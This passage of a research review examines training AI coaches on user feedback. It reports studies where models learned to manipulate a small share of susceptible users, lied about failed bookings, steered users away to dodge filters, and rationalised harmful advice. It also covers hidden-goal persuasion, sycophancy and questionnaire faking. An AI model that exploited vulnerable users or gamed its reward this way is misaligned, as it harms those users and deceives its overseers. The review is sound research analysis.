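The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned it.

At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that could reward harm. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the user descriptions didn't say who was gullible. If a company read 100 random conversations from such a product, on average only two would involve a susceptible user.

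Williams and colleagues used LLM judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely helped in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

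Even without that extra training, standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored about the same as the original model. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A virtue coach could therefore manipulate users even while explaining how its advice serves their growth.

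The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. They also describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They showed that training can lead a model to find and exploit this weakness if some users have it.

### Larger models and subtler cues

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the rest. Larger models tended to show a smaller gap in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but a larger gap in the advice and politics settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

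The therapy prompt told the model that it was a therapist and stated which users were vulnerable, which tended to make larger models careful. In the advice setting, the model had to infer susceptibility from how much a message seemed to seek approval, and larger models were better at noticing and exploiting that tone. Few users of a patience app will say that they are easily influenced, so the advice setting is probably the better guide to what a coach would learn.

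Checking a model before training wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. Three models from one family started with no gap, and one of them later became more exploitative than the family's smallest models. Scores on most safety benchmarks also didn't predict which models would become harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test models close in size to today's leading ones.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports the same problem in experiments outside advice. Models that learned from simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media became more successful in all three, but their behaviour also became more harmful.

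### Training on real people's reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict when a user would add a "love" heart to a reply, which happens about once in a thousand replies. They then trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts while also being helpful and safe. In a live test, the version trained most heavily to earn hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

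Training for hearts also made the chatbot say goodbye more, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes kept saying goodbye to someone who was still typing. The versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

This is much milder than encouraging drug use, perhaps because the safety and helpfulness rewards limited the damage. But the researchers compared results by type of conversation, not by how suggestible users were, so they wouldn't have noticed if a small group of suggestible users received worse advice. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more open to influence.

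*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of 15 versions of a social chatbot, shows how a developer can tell that training has gone too far. A scoring model trained on user conversations rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat win rates above 65% as a warning.

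The researchers could tell within about a week whether people were using the chatbot more, but a company that wants users to become more patient has to wait much longer to learn that its score is misleading.

### Rewarding better feelings or better outcomes

Some researchers reward a model for improving a simulated user's emotional state, which is closer to rewarding a change in character. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changed after each reply, and took the final score as the chatbot's reward. Training raised a small model's result on an emotional-support test from 13.3 to 79.2, almost equal to GPT-4o's 79.9.

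However, the same kind of simulated user also graded the test. The trained model's skills carried over only partly to everyday chat, where it scored 62.1, up from 37.8 but well below GPT-4o's 80.9. *EIBench* (2026) also rewards individual replies that leave the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage.

A chatbot's response can make users feel better without making them behave better. If it tells a man who has insulted his sister that she deserved it, he may feel much better but will be less likely to apologize.

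Asking for ratings later can help when the outcome is easy to check. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose but the value of their purchases fell so far that, on average, they would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot falsely said that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and value both rose. A study with real participants also favoured this method.

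It works because the chatbot's description can't change a television's resolution. A patience coach, however, may change the person who later gives the rating.

### Spotting manipulation in a conversation

Reading conversations can reveal some manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models hidden business goals, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen promoted the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money problems to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in no more than 2.1% of replies, which shows that models can resist such instructions. Because the goals came from instructions, the results don't show what models would learn from training.

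The researchers then trained detectors to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from other sales talk. The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose LLM judges were right at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors missed more cases when customers were vulnerable, possibly because comforting people and exploiting them involve many of the same words. They also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were not in their training data.

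This is a serious problem for a virtue coach, which has good reasons to mention a user's guilt or loneliness. "You said you felt bad about ignoring your mother" could help the user think or pressure her into doing another exercise. A detector trained on customers with money problems might well fail to distinguish the two.

Even a perfect detector of manipulative behaviour wouldn't show how much the manipulation affected people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both models' behaviour and its effects on people in three countries. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study of 10,101 participants found that a model's tendency to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well its manipulation works.

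### How far simulated users resemble people

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations without hurting anyone, but they can be poor substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators consistently gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models weren't always more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites other research that found language models playing users are too predictable and cooperative. If an AI coach were trained on such users, few of its training conversations would involve someone who argues, lies or stops replying.

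*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that tests with simulated users poorly estimate how well assistants perform and hide differences between demographic groups. That matters when the people at risk are a small minority.

Whether a model is rewarded for asking questions can depend on the source of the feedback. In the therapy and advice settings, Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking the user questions raised the simulated satisfaction ratings, but Meta's chatbot, trained on hearts from real users, asked fewer questions. The simulators weren't necessarily wrong, because a heart and a satisfaction rating measure different things. Still, a coach that works mainly by asking questions could turn out very differently depending on which signal its developer chose.

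In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues made user simulators more realistic by training them on real conversations and having them produce private thoughts and a rating after each reply. The simulators' ratings worked as well for training as those of a separate judge. But conversations with a chatbot contain little information about how someone treats a brother or colleague afterwards, so even a realistic simulator may be a poor guide to changes in character.

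### From approval to a virtue score

Nobody has published an experiment that trains a chatbot to raise its users' virtue scores, so we can only infer the results from existing experiments.

A virtue score might avoid some of the problems with rewarding approval. If the patience app's judge grades what the user writes, the coach earns no reward for praising a rude draft unless the praise makes the next one better. A sufficiently accurate judge would reward good coaching. But if the judge can be fooled, the coach will be rewarded for anything that gets users to write what the judge scores highly.

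A language model rewarded for virtuous user responses could ask questions with obvious virtuous answers. If it asks, "Would you rather understand your sister or punish her?", almost everyone will choose understanding, and the judge may give them a high score. The model could also praise users whenever they talk about patience, so that they talk about it more, whether or not they practise it.

Avoiding hard subjects would also increase the coach's reward, as easy prompts would. When a user got angry, the coach might change the subject or end the session early. Similarly, the booking model tried to discourage travel and Meta's model said goodbye prematurely. Both models learned to end or redirect conversations because doing so could increase their reward.

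Finally, the coach could concentrate on suggestible users. Someone who badly wants the coach's approval may adopt its phrases in a day, while a stubborn user might take months to change. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations with Claude. People who asked for moral verdicts, such as whether they had been wrong in an argument, rarely challenged the answers. A coach could quickly raise such users' scores by telling them what a patient person would say.

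The evidence is stronger for some parts of this inference than for others:

| Step in the inference | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Training on user responses can reward unhelpful replies | Shown in several experiments | Shown for hearts |
| A model can learn to change what users do to earn more reward | Shown in an unrealistic advice setting | Shown for chatbot use, but not for conduct elsewhere |
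| Training can make a model target susceptible users | Shown | Not tested |
| Training on a virtue score causes the same problems | Not tested | Not tested |

Researchers could train two copies of an AI coach with simulated users, rewarding one for the users' approval and the other for their virtue scores. If only the first learned to flatter users or avoid difficult subjects, that would be good evidence for the virtue score. If both did, a company would have reason not to try the score on real users.

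## Trials of software meant to change moral judgement or character

Several teams have tested whether software can change people's moral judgement or character, using chatbots that argue about right and wrong, chatbots that flatter, and an app that coaches people to change their personality. None of this software learned from a virtue score, but the trials show how easily people's answers change and whether their friends notice any difference.

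### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read about eight wrongful acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to shift the immorality rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether dogs are better than cats. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

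The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked one at random. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people who received arguments for both and completed the follow-up.

| | Immorality: before | After the chat | Two weeks later | Punishment: before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
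| Pushed toward strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Pushed toward leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Chat about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

The abstract gives the shifts in immorality ratings as effect sizes between 0.7 and 2.1, which sound very large. On the rating scale, people became 1.25 points stricter about acts they had thought minor and 0.39 points more lenient about acts they had thought serious. With all 47 people included, the lenient shift was slightly larger, as ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues say the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings could easily be chance.

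The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and required it to ask questions, offer comparisons and never reveal which way it was pushing. It might bring up irreversible harm to make someone stricter, or the pressure the wrongdoer was under to make someone more lenient. A Socratic coach uses the same methods, but this chatbot hid its aim, so it was manipulative in both directions on accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence.

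### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot nearly always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 may be in a severe mood that day, and her next rating will probably be closer to her usual one. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look just like persuasion in this experiment.

The bottom row of the table doesn't rule it out, because that row averages high and low ratings together. If the high ones drifted down and the low ones drifted up, the average would barely change. The study's overall persuasion index has the same weakness. The index counts any movement toward the middle as a success for acts the chatbot discussed, while upward and downward movements cancel out for the other acts.

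In a supplementary check, Teng and colleagues split the acts that the chatbot hadn't discussed into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Right after the chat, ratings had changed significantly for the discussed acts but for neither undiscussed group, which is good evidence that the immediate shift wasn't drift. Two weeks later, ratings of the undiscussed acts that started above 5 had fallen too, so some of the leniency at that point would have appeared without any persuasion. The researchers take the result as support for lasting persuasion, because ratings of the discussed acts held steady over the same period. But this compares the second rating with the third, and a claim about lasting change needs to compare the first with the third. The shift toward strictness was larger and is harder to explain away, though it was measured in only 26 people.

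People had 13 seconds to rate an act, so thinking about it for five minutes may also make their ratings more moderate. A better experiment would include one chatbot that discussed the act without trying to change the rating, and another that tried to move some people from 7 up to 8. Regression to the mean can't explain a move away from the middle.

The evidence that participants didn't notice the influence is weaker still. Teng and colleagues infer this from participants' ratings of the persuading and neutral chatbots, which were about equal for likeability and convincingness. But people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot was meant to do would have been more direct.

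Punishment ratings moved in the same direction as immorality ratings, but only about 40% to 70% as far. With both directions combined, the effect on punishment was detectable right after the chat but not two weeks later. The researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate kind of judgement. Someone could reasonably come to see nepotism as less immoral and still want the manager disciplined. Even so, a company that evaluated this chatbot by immorality ratings, which it was instructed to change, would get a more favourable result than one that used punishment ratings.

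*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which AI systems gave moral advice with better or worse justifications. Few people adopted the badly justified advice, which is somewhat reassuring, but a chatbot can give good reasons for one side and leave out the other.

### Flattery and apologies

Chatbots can also affect people's moral judgement by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster about half the time. The models tested included GPT-4o, which has since been retired, and some newer models flatter less.

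In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed the user's behaviour and the other disapproved of it. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and 0.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, with willingness to repair the relationship 1.45 points lower in one and 1.03 points lower in the other. This may be because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels.

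The closest these experiments came to measuring conduct was in letters that participants wrote to the other person. Among participants who got disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who were flattered. This analysis was exploratory, and writing a letter for a researcher is easier than apologizing to someone in real life, but the letters are still better evidence of conduct than participants' ratings of their own willingness.

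These comparisons all compare flattery with disapproval, so they can't show which of the two changed people. Flattery may have put them off apologizing, or criticism may have prompted apologies they wouldn't otherwise have made. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

If criticism caused part of the effect, that is encouraging for a coach willing to disagree with its users. But rewarding the coach for users' apologies would be a mistake. An apology was probably due in the imagined quarrels, because a crowd had already judged the participant's side to be wrong, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones. A coach rewarded for every apology could learn to tell all its users that they were wrong, including a woman whose brother had borrowed her money and insulted her when she asked for it back.

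Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to return to it. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or return visits would therefore pick the flattering one, which produced fewer apologies. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

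Flattering AI may also affect how people see their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 people. By the end of one that lasted three weeks, people who had been talking to a flattering AI were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their offline social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was better.

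These findings are self-reported, and nobody asked the participants' friends whether the friendships had suffered. But they suggest a similar risk with a patience coach. A coach that is available at midnight and always replies calmly could make a tired sister seem unreasonable by comparison.

### Advice that people say they followed

People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later, an unusually high rate for a study of this kind.

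By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The hobby result makes the first figure less striking, since some people will apparently say they followed advice from almost any conversation. More than 60% of people reported following even the advice with the most serious potential consequences. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user slightly raised the share who said they had followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

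The chatbot's advice produced no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The advice could still have been good, since a man who apologizes to his son on a chatbot's advice may feel miserable for two weeks and still have done the right thing.

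People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with anyone's problems. The difference therefore doesn't show that the advice worked, though a company could easily mistake it for proof. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Others may report both because they think the researchers hope to hear it.

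Chat logs are not a much better guide to what people do. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) gave 38 students an AI well-being coach for a week and classified the messages they sent. The students clearly accepted a suggestion in 4.9% of messages and adjusted or rejected one in 5.8%. But a message counted as compliance if a student wrote that they had started working, whether or not they had, and the study didn't measure any change in the students.

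### Practising empathy with an AI coach

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports the recent trial that most resembles the patience app. Participants practised responding to someone's personal or workplace troubles, and 478 of them received two rounds of feedback from an AI coach. The coach commented on six habits: validating emotions, encouraging the other person to say more, showing understanding, and avoiding unsolicited advice, dismissive replies and talk about oneself.

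After the coaching, participants used more of the strategies recommended in models of empathic communication. The length of the conversations didn't explain this increase. Participants improved in the habits that the coach's feedback had focused on.

Good teaching and stock phrases would both produce that match. The skill is still worth having. Some people care a great deal about their friends but answer every complaint with a list of solutions, and two rounds of feedback might be enough to help them. It is still unknown whether they would listen any better to a friend on the phone a month later.

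Searches found no trials of AI coaching in patience, honesty or moral reasoning that recorded how people treated others afterwards. Some studies of moral coaching have no users. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, argue that an AI moral assistant should be judged by how far it helps users develop their own moral judgement. They had five models play four kinds of adviser, gave them scripted lines from imaginary users, and scored the 360 replies on qualities such as support for the user's autonomy.

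Even the ranking of the advisers depends on the scoring formula. The Socratic adviser had the highest average, 5.95 out of 7, but a "virtue exemplar" that averaged 5.64 came first overall because the final score also rewarded even scores across the six qualities.

### Three months with a personality coach

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a smartphone app called PEACH on 1,523 adults. The study predates today's chatbots, but it is the best available model of a trial in which outsiders judged a character app. Each person chose to increase or decrease one of the "Big Five" personality traits. For three months a chatbot sent them information, small tasks, feedback and encouragement. A randomly chosen group waited a month before starting.

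Participants who got the app reported more change than those still waiting for it. People who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and those who wanted to decrease one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners also reported an increase, of 0.35 standard deviations, but no significant change in people trying to decrease a trait. The reported changes were still there three months after the coaching ended, so the trial included something close to a withdrawal test.

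This is the strongest evidence in the section that software can help people change in ways that others notice, but the waiting-list group got the app after a month, so there was no untreated group for the next two months or the follow-up. The waiting-list group didn't move toward their goals during that first month, which is some evidence against regression to the mean. But people may sign up for a coach when they feel unusually anxious, and many would feel better six months later anyway.

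Most participants also dropped out. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) report in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* that only 552 of the 1,523 (36%) completed the questionnaire at the end of the three months. Those who stayed had been more conscientious at the start than those who left, according to both themselves and their friends.

Olaru and colleagues then looked at narrower parts of each trait in the three largest groups, whose members wanted to become less anxious and moody, more conscientious, or more extraverted. The table shows how much each group had changed since the start, in standard deviations.

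| Part of the trait | Own rating, end of coaching | Own rating, three months later | What friends and family reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 | A smaller drop that could be chance |
| Organization | +0.42 | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Productiveness | +0.64 | +0.93 | No significant change |
| Responsibility | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
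| Sociability | +0.89 | +1.00 | No significant change |
| Assertiveness | No significant change | No significant change | +0.40 three months after the coaching |

People reported becoming much more sociable, but their friends noticed only an increase in assertiveness, which the participants hadn't reported. The groups were small, with observers for only 76 people in the extraversion group at the end of the coaching, so the study could have missed real changes. Still, a company that relied on users' own ratings would have announced a large gain in sociability that the users' friends hadn't confirmed.

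Responsibility, which covers being reliable and not careless, is the closest thing in the table to a virtue, and participants reported the least change in it. People who wanted to be more conscientious came to see themselves as better organized and more productive, which mostly benefits them. They agreed more strongly that they were steady and dependable, but not that they were reliable.

Few people came to the app to improve how they treated others. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, the three most popular goals accounted for 77% of choices. The other six, including greater agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, made up the remaining 23%.

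A later trial found a larger effect but had fewer ways to check it. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* tested an app combined with scheduled remote coaching sessions in people with multiple sclerosis and healthy older adults. Scores on a conscientiousness questionnaire rose by 0.93 standard deviations among those who received the intervention and didn't change among those on a waiting list. But only 44 of the 60 participants finished, and people who have spent 12 weeks working on their conscientiousness may want to believe it has improved, which could raise their questionnaire scores.

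Observers have biases too. PEACH users recruited their own, some of whom probably knew what the user was trying to change and wanted to be encouraging. Olaru and colleagues think the observers were more likely to have missed real changes. Most had known the person well for a long time and may have dismissed new behaviour as a passing phase. Others may never have seen the behaviour. A friend, for example, has little chance to see how productive someone is at work.

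Patience should be easier for the right observer to judge. If a woman stops snapping at her brother, he is the person most likely to know. But if she has snapped at him for 20 years, he may need more than three calm months to believe that she has changed.

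## Character questionnaires and what happens when stakes are attached

Nobody in the personality-coaching trial had anything to gain by claiming to have become more sociable. That would change if a company rewarded its patience coach for users' answers to a questionnaire, or gave users a discount for good answers. Employers and schools have attached stakes to measures of character, or tried to, and researchers have studied how people's scores can rise without any growth in character.

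### What self-ratings and teachers' ratings measure

On a self-report scale, people rate statements such as "I finish whatever I begin" from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Their scores can rise because they have changed, because they want to look good, or because they have started judging themselves less strictly.

People can badly misjudge their own character. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) cites a study in which prisoners rated themselves above the average community member on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. It also warns of "rating inversions", in which better people rate themselves lower than worse people do. For example, a man who knows little about sexism may think he is free of it, while someone who has thought hard about it notices traces in himself. A patience scale could likewise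 put some of an app's least patient users near the top.

Teachers can compare a pupil with hundreds of others. Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, suggest that this may be why teachers' ratings predict later outcomes better than ratings by pupils or their parents. But a teacher sees her pupils mainly in class, so a boy who is considerate in front of her and cruel on the bus home can still score well. If her school's reputation depends on the ratings, she also has a reason to rate generously.

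A patience app's users don't have teachers, so the company would have to ask friends or colleagues. According to Sun and Schwitzgebel, the ideal judge knows the person well but doesn't particularly like them. Friends nominated by users may also be reluctant to report anything bad if it could have consequences.

### Faking a good personality

Psychologists have measured faking by telling people to answer a personality questionnaire as an ideal job candidate would. In a 1999 meta-analysis of such experiments by Viswesvaran and Ones, faking raised scores by 0.50 standard deviations when researchers compared separate groups, and by 0.70 when the same people answered both honestly and dishonestly (reported in Martínez and Salgado, 2021, *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*).

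Real applicants exaggerate less. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with people who weren't applying for anything. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations, as summarized by Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*. (Birkeland and colleagues' abstract gives slightly lower figures for applicants, such as 0.45 for conscientiousness.)

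| Trait | Same people, faking compared with honest | Applicants compared with non-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.50 |

A rise of 0.89 would take someone from the middle of the group to above about 81% of it. The best available character app, PEACH, raised people's ratings of themselves by 0.52 in three months of coaching, so faking can produce a larger gain in one sitting than the app did in that time.

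The figures for applicants are less certain than those from the experiments, because applicants may differ from other people in ways unrelated to faking. But the pattern fits what employers want. Applicants scored much higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, which matter in almost any job, and only slightly higher on agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness. Birkeland and colleagues also found that the pattern changed for certain jobs, such as sales. People seem to exaggerate whatever traits they think will be rewarded, as they did when they presented themselves to an AI assessor. If an app rewarded kindness, its users would probably exaggerate how kind they are.

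Stakes can also raise scores on honesty scales. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a comparison in which people who completed a personality questionnaire as part of a job application scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on sincerity, and 0.86 higher on fairness, than people who completed it for research. Some of the applicants were presumably exaggerating their honesty.

Exaggeration can change how people rank because they differ in how much they want to fake and how well they do it. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* points out that faking well takes some understanding of how an employer will interpret the answers. A score with stakes attached may partly measure that understanding.

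One remedy is to make people choose between statements that sound about equally good, such as "I keep my promises" and "I comfort people who are upset". Martínez and Salgado found that these forced-choice questionnaires resist faking, though some formats do so much better than others. Huber and colleagues tested them on 652 online workers, telling some to fake and giving others only a subtle incentive to do so. Forced choice substantially reduced exaggeration. However, people still seemed to favour the traits that mattered for work, and their faked scores predicted outcomes no better than faked scores on ordinary scales.

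In that experiment, faking made the ordinary scales better at predicting the outcomes but worse as measures of personality. Most of the outcomes, including job performance and grades, were self-reported, so people who flattered themselves on the scales may have done the same when reporting outcomes. A company that checked its patience scale against other questionnaires could mistake the resulting correlation for proof that the scale works.

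Stakes usually have the opposite effect and weaken the link between personality scores and outcomes. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues found this in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, which compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples, although for the least affected trait the correlation differed by only 0.05 on average. This directly measures a Goodhart effect, and a fairly mild one. But most applicants take such a test once and never see how it works, whereas a patience app's users would get regular feedback.

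### Moral reasoning tests and political views

Exaggerating is harder on a test that doesn't ask people to describe themselves. The Defining Issues Test, developed by the psychologist James Rest, presents moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. People rate and rank considerations that might bear on the decision. The main score depends on how highly they rank considerations of moral principle, as opposed to ones such as self-interest or keeping the law.

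In 1983, Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone had students take the test twice, once giving their own views and once answering as someone with extreme political views would. Right-wing and centrist students scored higher when they answered as a left-wing radical. They hadn't matured between attempts, so they must already have been able to recognize the higher-scoring considerations. Emler and his colleagues concluded that the test largely measures political outlook and that conservatives score lower because they disagree with those considerations.

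That conclusion is disputed. People can recognize what a radical would say without being able to reason that way about a new problem, so the test could still measure a real skill when people answer for themselves. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores*, a later study of accounting research, examined another apparent link between politics and scores. Using data on 115 students, it suggested that the link may have come from the seven-point scale used to classify people's politics, not from an ideology built into the test. This weakens one piece of evidence for political bias, but Emler's students still raised their scores on request.

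Intelligence may also raise scores. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, found that exceptionally bright adolescents outscored college freshmen four to five years older. The adolescents may have been morally precocious, or just better at understanding the test's statements.

If a company rewarded a coach for raising users' scores on such a test, the coach could succeed by shifting users' politics to the left or by teaching them which sentences sound principled. The company might not notice either effect, and in the first case it would have changed its users' political opinions in the name of moral development.

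### Demanding schools and lower self-ratings

Even people who answer honestly can give misleading ratings. A pupil rating how hard she works has to compare herself with some standard, which she gets largely from the people around her. Researchers call the resulting error reference bias. It can make a school that improves its pupils appear to have made them worse.

*Promise and Paradox* (West, Kraft and colleagues, 2016) found signs of this among 1,368 eighth graders at 32 public schools in Boston. Pupils who rated themselves higher on conscientiousness, self-control and grit (persistence toward long-term goals) had made larger test-score gains since fourth grade. But schools with higher average self-ratings had not made larger gains.

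Some of the schools were charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Five of them had strict discipline, high expectations and more applicants than places, so they admitted pupils by lottery. This let the researchers compare applicants who were offered a place with applicants who weren't. They estimated that each year at one of these schools had the following effects:

| Outcome | Effect of one year |
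|---|---|
| Maths score | +0.11 standard deviations |
| Days absent | −1.4 |
| Self-rated self-control | −0.21 standard deviations |
| Self-rated conscientiousness | −0.16 standard deviations |
| Self-rated grit | −0.12 standard deviations |

West and colleagues think it more likely that the pupils had raised their standards than that the schools had weakened their self-control. Pupils who had lost self-control would probably miss more school and get suspended more often, but these pupils missed fewer days and got suspended about as often as before. They also described their teachers as stricter and their schools as more demanding than pupils at ordinary district schools did. The evidence is only suggestive, because the lottery comparison included just 200 pupils and those offered places had lower earlier test scores, which the analysis had to adjust for.

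Asking about specific acts didn't solve the problem. Pupils reported how often they had, for example, interrupted other students, on a scale from "almost never" to "at least once a day", and their self-control ratings still fell. A strict school may make pupils notice interruptions they would once have ignored.

Lira and colleagues tested the explanation more directly, using data on 229,685 adolescents. In Mexico, they compared successive year groups within each of 562 high schools. Pupils with better grades rated themselves grittier, but those whose schoolmates had better grades rated themselves less gritty. Lasting differences between schools can't explain this, because each school was compared with itself.

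A second study, of 21,818 pupils in one American district, found that pupils rated themselves slightly less conscientious if their classmates had high grades. The grades of other pupils at the same school made no difference. The researchers also asked how long someone would have to work to have done "a lot of homework". Pupils with high-achieving classmates gave longer times, so their standards differed.

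The third study followed 1,278 seniors from 15 charter schools for six years. Within a school, students who rated themselves grittier were more likely to graduate from college, but schools with higher average grit ratings had lower college graduation rates. The contradiction disappeared when the researchers used a computer task in which students could either practise easy subtraction or play games and watch videos. Students who did more subtraction were more likely to graduate, and so were those at schools where students did more of it on average. With only 15 schools, some other difference between them could have caused the reversal, but it is what we would expect from reference bias.

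Lira and colleagues estimate that peers who perform one standard deviation better academically lower a student's self-rating by 10–20% of a standard deviation. They consider this a minimum, because such peers probably also make the student work harder, which should raise the rating.

### How a good coach could lower its own score

A patience coach could change its users' standards too. Suppose a woman rates her patience at 7 out of 10 in January because she rarely shouts. The coach teaches her to notice when she sighs, interrupts or answers sarcastically. By June she does these things half as often, but she now counts them as impatience and gives herself a 6.

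Suppose the company also tests a second version, which tells users that most people lose their temper more than they do. Its users behave as before but rate themselves at 8. In an A/B test on self-rated patience, the company would keep the second version and drop the one that helped. No user has to lie for this to happen, so neither a promise of confidentiality nor a forced-choice format would prevent it.

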